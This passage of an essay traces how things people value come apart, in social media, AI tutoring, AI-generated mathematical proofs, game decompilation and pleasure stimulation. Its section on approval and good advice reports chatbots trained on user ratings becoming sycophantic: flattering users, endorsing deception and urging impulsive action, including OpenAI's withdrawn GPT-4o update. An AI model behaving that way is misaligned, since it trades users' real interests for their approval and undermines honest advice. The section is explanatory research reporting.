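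The numbers are small partly by choice, though. Hospitals could keep many more of these bodies working for weeks or months, but they stop because most families and doctors see no point in continuing. The small numbers are therefore weak evidence of what the technology can do. The ventilator divided the concept of being alive just by moving air in and out of the lungs, which took no unusual capability.

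The case is less of a problem for the moderate version, which says that separations below the threshold are mild and correctable. A brain-dead patient's consciousness cannot be restored, so for that patient the separation of consciousness from bodily life is permanent. But the ventilator did not cause the loss of consciousness, and without it the patient would have lost bodily life too. Other patients recover both because a ventilator kept them alive. The ventilator therefore mainly caused disagreement about what being alive means, rather than a loss like the one caused by cheap, energy-dense food.

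The rarity of such cases also helps explain how a law with a vague rationale could settle practice for forty years. Few families ever had to live with an answer they disagreed with. If a tenth of the population spent years in Jahi McMath's condition, every family would know someone whose status was in dispute, and lawmakers would find it much harder to avoid saying what people in that condition had lost.

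## Social media: what people use and what they want

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that social media platforms had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025, and that a typical user spent more than two hours a day on them. Economists usually take heavy use of a product as a sign that people benefit from it, but asking people what social media is worth gives a less clear answer.

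In 2018 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked one group of Facebook users how much they would pay for a month's access. The median answer was 1 dollar, and nearly half would pay nothing. He asked a second group how much someone would have to pay them to stop using it for a month, and the median answer was 59 dollars. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein 2026) adds a larger national survey in which the medians for Facebook users were 5 and 99 dollars, a ratio of about twenty. When people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, they usually demand about twice as much. Sunstein suggests that some people refused on principle to pay for something that had always been free, and that others use the app even though they think it is a waste of time. So neither price reliably measures how much good the app does them.

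### How a feed chooses what to show

Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which means how likely a user is to react to them. The system first gathers posts that it could show. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that this user will like each post, reply to it or share it. The system multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

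score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share).

The posts with the highest scores appear first. Video apps also count how long the user is likely to watch.

Suppose the ranking formula counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3. An insulting post about politics has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.65 and appears above the photo. The user might say afterwards that they would rather have seen the photo, but the formula doesn't include that preference, or the user's sleep or mood. If the company keeps whichever version of the formula produces the most engagement, it selects for posts that provoke reactions, much as food companies that follow sales can select for softness.

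In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm of Twitter (now X) with the posts users would have seen if shown the newest first, and asked users about them. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said such posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

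Milli and colleagues also explored a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. If it did, this ranking too would have a drawback for anyone who values hearing from the other side.

The audit is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want to read about politics. It doesn't show that social media gives people one thing they value at the expense of another, because engagement could be a poor proxy even if the things people value didn't conflict. Researchers have tested for such a conflict by paying users to stop using social media.

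### Paying people to stop

The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2020. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users through advertisements and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was 100 dollars. About 61 per cent would accept less than 102 dollars, and the researchers paid a random half of these people to deactivate. Those who deactivated became happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed. The overall improvement was about 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated to be 25 to 40 per cent of the usual benefit of therapy.

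After this better month, the people who had deactivated Facebook still wanted a median of about $86 to stay off it for another month. Sunstein considers several explanations. They may have stuck close to the figure they had first named, or the improvement may have been too small to notice. They may also have wanted things from Facebook other than happiness. People who stayed on it knew more about politics, and many use it to keep up with friends and relatives. If this last explanation is right, the experiment found two goods in conflict, since leaving Facebook made people slightly happier but less well informed.

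Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later ran a much larger study before the 2020 US presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of each group 150 dollars to stay off for six weeks. The others received 25 dollars to stay off for only the first week. Participants reported before and after how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

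| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where it would move someone at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Share of the average benefit of a psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
| Reduction in use of the platform (minutes a day) | 37 | 20 |

The average effect was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is also less certain, because it lost statistical significance when Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

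People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs that way. The study therefore mostly compares one app with others, and gives little evidence about what would happen if people put their phones down and went out with friends.

Women aged 18 to 24 may have benefited most from leaving Instagram. Their emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. People with above-median use of the platforms did not benefit significantly more than the rest. But the comparison group averaged only 51 minutes a day on the Facebook app and 25 on Instagram, so the study provides little evidence about people who spend most of their waking hours on such apps.

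Meta, which owns both platforms, invited users to take part, and fewer than 1 per cent did. Those who took part were willing to leave the platforms for 25 dollars a week. People who depend on them for work or friendships probably declined. An even more important limitation is that each participant left while nearly everyone they knew stayed.

### A trap without a mistake

Suppose a student is deciding whether to use a video app. Zero stands for how well off she would be if nobody at her university used it.

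| | Other students use it | Other students do not |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −2 | 4 |
| She stays off | −8 | 0 |

If the others use the app, she loses 2 by joining them and 8 by staying off, because she would miss jokes, plans and gossip. If the others don't use it, she gains 4 by using it, since she can enjoy the videos without keeping up with her classmates. She is better off using it in either case, and so is every other student. So they all use it and end up at −2, though they would all be at 0 if none of them did.

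None of them has made a mistake, since a student may know exactly what the app does to her and still lose by deleting it. Better information or more self-control would help someone who regrets a snack bought on impulse, but might not help her. Sunstein compares this to a party that someone wishes the host had cancelled. If it goes ahead, she attends, because staying away might offend her friends or let them grow closer without her.

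In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied more than 1,000 American college students to test whether TikTok and Instagram work like this. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a student selected to take part would receive it if it was higher than the amount they had asked for. Exaggerating could not raise a student's payment, but it could make them miss an offer they would have liked.

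The researchers then described a large-scale deactivation at the student's university. In one version, the researchers would offer all the other participating students money to deactivate their accounts, and the student had to say how much they would need to deactivate theirs. In another, the student could choose to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own, and could either ask to be paid for this or pay for it.

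| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment demanded to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment demanded to quit when others have offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

These figures imply how much users expect to lose by being left out. Write u(1, X) for the value of using the app when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) for the value of staying off. Let u(0, 0), a campus without the app, be zero. For TikTok, the payment to quit alone gives u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55. The payment for everyone to quit gives u(1, X) = −24. So

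u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −79.

The average user would rather have no TikTok on campus than use it, but expects being the only one without it to be far worse. The payoffs in the example above are roughly these averages, in tens of dollars. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −53.

The middle row of the table shows that students still wanted 39 dollars to leave TikTok when the others had offers to leave too. Some of the others would presumably have stayed, and most students also have friends elsewhere, but the figure still suggests that each student would be tempted to return if everyone agreed to quit. Sunstein therefore says that users would need a binding agreement.

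Users who wished they could switch a platform off for everyone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76 per cent of them on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. Students who did not use TikTok were even keener to get rid of it, and 83 per cent of them would pay to do so. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to test whether students were simply hostile to technology companies. On average, students wanted to keep the map apps, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them.

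The number of users in the trap is harder to establish. When money was at stake, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users valued a campus-wide deactivation. When simply asked, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. A month without TikTok may appeal to students who would not want to lose it for good. Fewer than half of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and 39 per cent of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram. Including them lowers the overall share for Instagram to about 47 per cent.

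The group deactivation was also unlikely to happen, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to take part and on average only 7 per cent belonged to the survey company's panel. Students nevertheless put the chance of it happening for Instagram at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. The students therefore probably meant their answers, though the result covers only young adults at American colleges.

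Students in this experiment expected to lose a great deal by quitting alone, but adults in the deactivation trials who did quit alone felt slightly better. The students may have been thinking of losses that don't show up as sadness or anxiety, such as not knowing what their friends were talking about. They may also have overestimated how bad quitting would be. Bursztyn and colleagues allow for this, since their method measures what people expect rather than what happens to them. If the fear is exaggerated, the trap is partly a mistake, and some users could escape by trying a month without the app. But people who tried a month without Facebook still wanted $86 to give it up for another month, so the experience did not change their minds very much. Donaldson (2026) explains in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that a platform can keep users without addicting them if leaving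 is worse than staying.

### Young people in different countries

If social media has harmed whole groups of friends at once, the harm might show up in the wellbeing of a generation. *World Happiness Report 2026* (edited by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility, and its contributors disagree about it.

They do agree that young people in some rich countries have become much less satisfied with their lives. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares how people under 25 rated their lives on a scale of 0 to 10 in 2006–2010 and in 2023–2025. The average fell by 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but it rose in 85 of the 136 countries with data. Over slightly different periods, it fell by about 0.3 points in Western Europe and rose by about 0.3 in Latin America. By 2022, at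 least 90 per cent of young people in all these regions had used social media in the past month, so use alone cannot explain why the trends differ.

The amount of use may matter more. In 2022 an international study asked 15-year-old students in 47 countries how satisfied they were with their lives and how much time they spent on different online activities. Those who used social media for less than an hour a day were more satisfied on average than those who did not use it at all, and satisfaction was lower at higher levels of use. Girls in Western Europe who used it for more than seven hours a day scored almost a point lower than those who used it for less than one hour. The difference was almost half a point for boys there and close to zero for boys in the other countries.

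The lower average among non-users is consistent with a collective trap, since a teenager without the app misses what everyone else is doing, but it could also have other causes, such as having few friends to begin with. Non-users were also more likely than light users to be either very satisfied or very dissatisfied, which the average doesn't show. In most regions, girls who stayed off social media were the most likely of all to give their lives a perfect 10.

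Teenagers may also turn to social media because they are unhappy. Allcott and colleagues found that correlations in their data differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. The same caution applies to a survey in Mexico that Helliwell and colleagues analyse. People who used WhatsApp and Facebook more were more satisfied with their lives, while frequent users of X, Instagram and TikTok tended to have more negative feelings. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that apps built for keeping in touch do more good than apps that select content by algorithm. This is plausible, but people in the American trials felt better after leaving Facebook.

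Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the strongest case against the platforms in *Social media is harming adolescents*. They argue that social media is unsafe for adolescents, directly through cyberbullying and sexual extortion and indirectly through depression. They also argue that its rapid spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries. They cite companies' internal documents, experiments, studies that follow people over time, and surveys of young people, parents and teachers.

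In their own chapter, Helliwell and colleagues doubt that use explains much of the decline. The decline was larger in the United States than in Britain and Ireland, and they calculate that American teenagers' heavier internet use could explain 8 per cent of the difference for girls and 5 per cent for boys. A sense of belonging at school also mattered more than social media use. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from low to high belonging went with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain that went with moving from high to low social media use.

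That calculation assumes that the harm to each teenager depends on her own hours online. But a girl who suffers because her friends no longer meet after school may suffer just as much if she rarely uses the apps herself. Another chapter supports this idea with data from 30 European countries, where internet use goes with higher wellbeing among people whose peers use little social media, and with lower wellbeing as use among their peers increases. So the low estimate does not refute Haidt and Rausch. Latin America is a bigger problem for their argument, because young people there use social media just as widely and have become more satisfied. The platforms might do serious damage only in combination with another factor, such as weaker family ties, which would then be part of the cause.

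In another chapter, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compare three prominent expert reports on social media and adolescents. The reports reached different conclusions and shared fewer than 1 per cent of their sources. The volume's editors take a middle position, that heavy use is "an important part of the explanation" in some countries and that many other factors contribute. The evidence supports the view that heavy use contributes, but nobody has shown how much.

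### How large the loss is

The average adult who quits alone feels better, but by so little that many people would not notice. By this measure the separation is mild, as the moderate version of the claim requires. Young women on Instagram may gain about twice as much, which is still modest. Americans aged 18 to 24 scored 0.37 standard deviations worse on a scale of psychological distress in 2022 than in 2008, and the estimated benefit to that age group of leaving Instagram is about 17 per cent as large as that decline. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline, because one person taking a five-week break is very different from a whole population adopting the app over 15 years.

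The trials could miss most of a collective harm, because both groups live among people who use social media and any loss they share cancels out in the comparison. In the example of the student, a trial compares −2 with −8 and never measures the 0. The small effects therefore put no upper limit on what a generation may have lost, and the falls in some countries but not others do not show the size of any such loss either.

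A separation between what people use and what they want can also persist because people cannot coordinate, even when they have all the technology they need to correct it. Many of the students recognised the problem, and any of them could have deleted the app in a minute, but they expected to lose touch with their friends unless others left at the same time.

Governments can do some of the coordinating. In December 2025 Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16, and Denmark, France and Spain are planning similar laws. If a 14-year-old's whole class loses an app, the 14-year-old doesn't have to fear being the only one without it. But the adults who gave up Instagram spent the time on other apps, and teenagers may also switch to apps the law doesn't cover.

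## AI assistance: getting the result without what used to come with it

A pupil who works through an equation gets an answer and some practice at algebra. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually ends up understanding why it is true. Neither has to ask for the practice or the understanding, because until recently it was hard to get the answer or the proof without them. AI systems can now supply the answer or the proof alone. They are also among the most capable technologies in use, so they offer a test close to the capability level at which human values are supposed to start to separate.

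### Practice and learning

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues split nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils into three groups for maths practice. One used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, one used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and one had no AI. All then took an exam without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the chatbot group solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the group without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam. The group given hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the group without AI and did about as well on the exam.

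*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a loss of 0.19 standard deviations for the chatbot group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Bastani and colleagues think these pupils used the chatbot as a crutch. Copying may not explain the whole loss, though, because the chatbot got only about half the problems right, whereas the tutoring version was given the correct solutions. Pupils using current models, which seldom make mistakes in school maths, would see fewer errors but have less reason to check an answer by working it out.

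Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot got higher practice scores but learned less. The tutoring version removed this trade-off, but success in practice still diverged from learning, because its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI and learned no more than they did.

Later experiments suggest the same is true when people can ask AI for the answer. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code.

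Other trials had better results with AI designed for teaching. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes a university physics course in which students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active learning in class. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British schools supervised an AI that drafted their messages, and they approved most drafts unchanged. Their pupils did slightly better on the next topic than pupils whose tutors worked without AI, though the trial was too short to show whether the gain lasted.

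Researchers noticed this separation quickly. Bastani and colleagues first posted their results in July 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. But the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and the loss showed only when they took an exam without it. The tutoring version also helps only pupils who keep to it, because they can get a hint and then open an ordinary chatbot in another window. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites surveys of American science and engineering students in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers.

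The homework case is only weak evidence against the strong version of the claim, because correct homework is mostly a proxy for learning. But people want working software whether or not the programmer learned anything. If programmers keep producing it while losing the skill to write or check it, two things people value, working software and programming skill, will have separated. Hamsa Bastani similarly worries in Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI tools will never build the skills they need to use them well.

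### Approval and good advice

Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings. A rating shows whether an answer pleased someone, which is usually some evidence that it helped them. But agreement also pleases people, so training on ratings can reward flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. On the developer's main measure of quality, a candid answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The candid answer gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of users and the flattering one from 75 per cent. If the developer adds the thumbs-up rate to the reward with a weight of w, the totals are

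candid = 0.8 + 0.6w, flattering = 0.6 + 0.75w.

Training favours the candid answer when w is below about 1.3. Above that, it favours flattery, even though the developer still gives quality some weight and no user has asked for worse advice.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead.

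OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that it had finished by 30 April. By then its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users became dissatisfied over time with answers they had at first rated highly. Users could therefore distinguish what they approved of from what benefited them once they had seen enough of the model.

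Milder flattery is harder to notice. In October 2025 the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Flattering advice made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated it as better advice, trusted it more and were more willing to use the model again.

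In these experiments, people preferred responses that were worse for them, at least if repairing the relationship would have been good for the people involved. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, so nobody knows how many friendships suffered. But their results explain why we can't rely on complaints to expose the problem. Users objected to GPT-4o within days because its flattery was absurd, but they preferred subtler flattery.

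Withdrawing the update removed the worst of the flattery, but users went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o that had also flattered them somewhat. A developer can train a more candid model by giving ratings less weight, but users may then like the model less. The developer therefore faces much the same temptation as a social media company that ranks posts by engagement.

### Company from a chatbot

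Some people want company from a chatbot more than advice. Lonely people may be especially likely to use one, so even if users were lonelier than other people, this would not show that the chatbot caused their loneliness.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to separate cause from effect in a March 2025 study. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices. They told some people to discuss personal matters, gave others impersonal topics, and let the rest talk about anything. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally. The voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage was smaller among heavy users.

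People who used the chatbot most were lonelier and socialised less with others. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot, because every participant used one.

A chatbot lets people have attentive conversation without another person's company, much as a diary or a radio did to a lesser degree. The evidence doesn't yet show that people are getting more conversation from AI while their overall companionship stays the same or falls. Researchers began looking for harm early, but changing the chatbot's voice or the topic of conversation has not clearly made users less lonely.

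### Proofs that arrive before anyone understands them

The mathematician William Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," not theorems by themselves. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes him and describes how a theorem can come without understanding even when no AI is involved. David Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He never wrote out the proof, and he now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to do so.

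In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026), Terence Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He noted that explicit and implicit goals differ more in problem solving than in any other part of the profession. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he also feared that AI developers pursuing measurable achievements would separate the goals of mathematics from one another.

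On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that these papers solve 63 per cent of the problems in full and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Forty-two per cent of the results come with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. OpenAI began training the model only on 28 August, and it acknowledges in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace surprised its own mathematicians.

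The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them establishes the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI and that part of its construction was "some alien craziness". But she used GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, to piece together claims scattered through the paper, and expected to learn a lot from it.

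*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced in November that he and the model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The announcement was four pages long, and the formal proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

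Knowledge of which theorems are true has therefore diverged from understanding of why they are true, since the first grew overnight and the second hardly at all. The first can still lead to the second, because a proof gives mathematicians something to study. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) attributes to Timothy Gowers and another mathematician the view that only the order has changed, and that understanding will come some weeks after an AI proof instead of before it. Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gives this view some support, because within days he recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two very different problems.

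Whether mathematicians catch up also depends on how fast proofs arrive. If AI produced 100 important proofs a month and mathematicians could absorb 20, the backlog would grow by 80 a month, even if they understood every proof they studied. In a response quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Levent Doğan asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. If it learns to explain them well, one person may absorb far more. The essay itself argues that mathematicians should wait for an explanation before they accept a result. Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, would welcome useful truths whether or not people understand them.

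OpenAI has changed how it releases results. On 6 October it promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI proofs. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described new manuscripts as "raw research data" and announced that outside experts would act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand them. This may again give people understanding along with knowledge, but the experiment is too recent to judge.

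Each open problem that AI solves is also one fewer for a person to solve first, so getting the result conflicts with having the chance to find it. Better explanations cannot restore that chance. Nicholas Williams told Proofs and Prompts that an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart seemed to be ending, and that "this feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Wilton called open problems a resource that the community had built up over decades or even centuries and that gave it structure and long-term goals. Henry Bradford worried most about young people, who may no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

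Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that wanting to keep the fun for oneself is no reason for others to refrain. He is right that losing this fun doesn't by itself show OpenAI should have held back, but it can still be a real loss even if it is worth accepting.

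Not every mathematician who uses AI has less to do. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using language models to find references, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, and he has returned to ideas that had sat in his notes for years. The models he used still needed a lot of supervision, which left him plenty of mathematics to do, but more capable models may leave him less.

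### The game site that closed

Hobbyists who reverse-engineer old video games already find their work less needed. In *matching decompilation*, volunteers start from a finished game and write source code that a computer translates into exactly the same machine code. Players can then modify the game or run it on new machines, and the volunteers learn how its makers built it. A moderately large game used to take a group years.

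Luke Street set up decomp.dev in 2024 to track these projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* describes a meter rising by small fractions towards 100 per cent as volunteers matched each function. The meter was a good proxy for effort and understanding because nobody could move it far without both.

Early AI tools changed this only partly. Street, quoted by Moyse (2026) in *'The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken'*, explains that people had to clean up the tools' output and remove code that matched the original but that no programmer would plausibly have written. They still had to understand the game to finish decompiling it. Newer models follow complex directions better and write more natural code, so finishing a project now depends less on understanding the game. People began to copy unfinished projects and complete them with AI, sometimes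 against the wishes of the volunteers who had started them, or rushed to be the first to release barely working versions of games.

On 15 October 2026 Street announced that the site was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Street's complaint that AI had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game", played by people who wanted only to see the meter rise. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) reports his view that AI can speed up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code, but that careless use had broken the community.

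Getting finished games had come into conflict with sharing the work of finishing them. A volunteer who enjoyed the slow work could refuse to use AI, but could not stop a stranger from using it to complete the project. This resembles the trap students described with TikTok, where one person's restraint does not preserve what the group had. The community noticed the problem within about a year of a surge in AI projects, much sooner than the public health system noticed the effects of soft, energy-dense food.

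The fixes so far are modest. Before the site closed, Santabarbara (2026) reported in *A List Of Human-made Decomps & Recomps Has Arrived* on a list that leaves out AI projects. Kicevski (2026) reports in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* that Street removed the public index and stopped accepting new entries, but kept the existing project pages and their history. He thought one hobbyist could not practically enforce standards across hundreds of projects.

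Other communities have kept doing things that machines do better. Chess players bar computers from their tournaments, and more people play than ever. But chess players can always start a new game, while a group that wants to be the first to decompile a particular video game has only one chance. Its members can still ignore the finished version and do the work by hand, if they enjoy the work enough to do it without needing the result.

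## Separations expected from technology that does not yet exist

The volunteers who lost their website could still decompile games by hand. According to the claim about human values, people with much greater capabilities might lose something good and have no way to get it back. Nobody can check that prediction against history, but a crude form of one of the technologies involved, pleasure at the press of a button, has existed since the 1950s.

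### Pleasure on demand

The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner were testing whether rats would avoid electric shocks to the brain, but one rat kept going back to the corner where it had received them. Their 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would press a lever to shock themselves.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how strong the effect could be. When the current was off, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident, and at most five times an hour after that. When each press sent a brief current to the right part of the brain, some rats pressed 7,000 times an hour. They also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and endured far more pain to get there than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat.

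How much a rat pressed the pedal depended greatly on the position of the electrode. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and other drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to get enough. One pressed about 1,000 times a day when it had the pedal for an hour, and no more than that when it had the pedal for all 24.

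In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, so an electrode can separate what an animal pursues from what it needs to survive.

Few people have controlled such an electrode themselves. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath, who was trying to change a young man's sexual orientation, described how the man, known as patient B-19, pressed a button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers disconnected it. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain that also gave her erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family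 to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

Her behaviour is easier to understand with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between *wanting*, which makes an animal pursue something, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Berridge measures liking by facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer tried to eat but still showed normal liking for sugar. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrical stimulation made rats eat eagerly without increasing their liking for the food. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, but Berridge doubts that B-19 felt much, because the published accounts mostly describe desire.

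If Berridge is right, these experiments show desire separating from both health and pleasure, as it does in addiction, so they are poor evidence about pleasure on demand. Surgeons now routinely implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, and no market has appeared for implants that produce pleasure. Perhaps people don't want to live like Olds's rats, but brain surgery is also dangerous and expensive, and nobody has shown that an implant could make a healthy person happy for long.

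### The experience machine

A more attractive device would supply whole experiences. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines scientists using brain electrodes to make people floating in a tank think and feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. He asks whether readers would plug in for life. Those who refuse apparently care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

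Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants were against plugging in when Dan Weijers gave them the original scenario in 2014, and 71 per cent were when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018. Participants were more willing to accept pleasant experiences from a pill, which roughly half said they would take in Hindriks and Douven's study.

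The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were reluctant to leave the life they knew, whether or not it was real. In 2010 he asked students to imagine that their whole life had been a simulation, and offered to unplug them. 46 per cent preferred to stay, though nearly all should have accepted if they valued reality above everything else. When he added that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent preferred to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users already find meaning in simulated experiences.

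His experiment is also flawed, because someone who unplugs from a lifelong simulation loses everyone they have ever loved. A student who stays may value reality but value those people more. The surveys support the modest conclusion that many people value contact with reality and would give some of it up for other things, but they are a poor guide to what people would do with a real machine.

A person who values real friendship could decline to plug into the experience machine, but this would not help much if all their friends plugged in. The students who felt trapped on TikTok faced a mild version of this problem. Nozick set it aside by supposing that everyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

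### Choosing how many people exist

Another prediction is that total and average utilitarians will diverge once we can create people, or digital minds, in any number. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians want the highest welfare per person. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of people, so the two views rank every outcome in the same order as long as that number is fixed.

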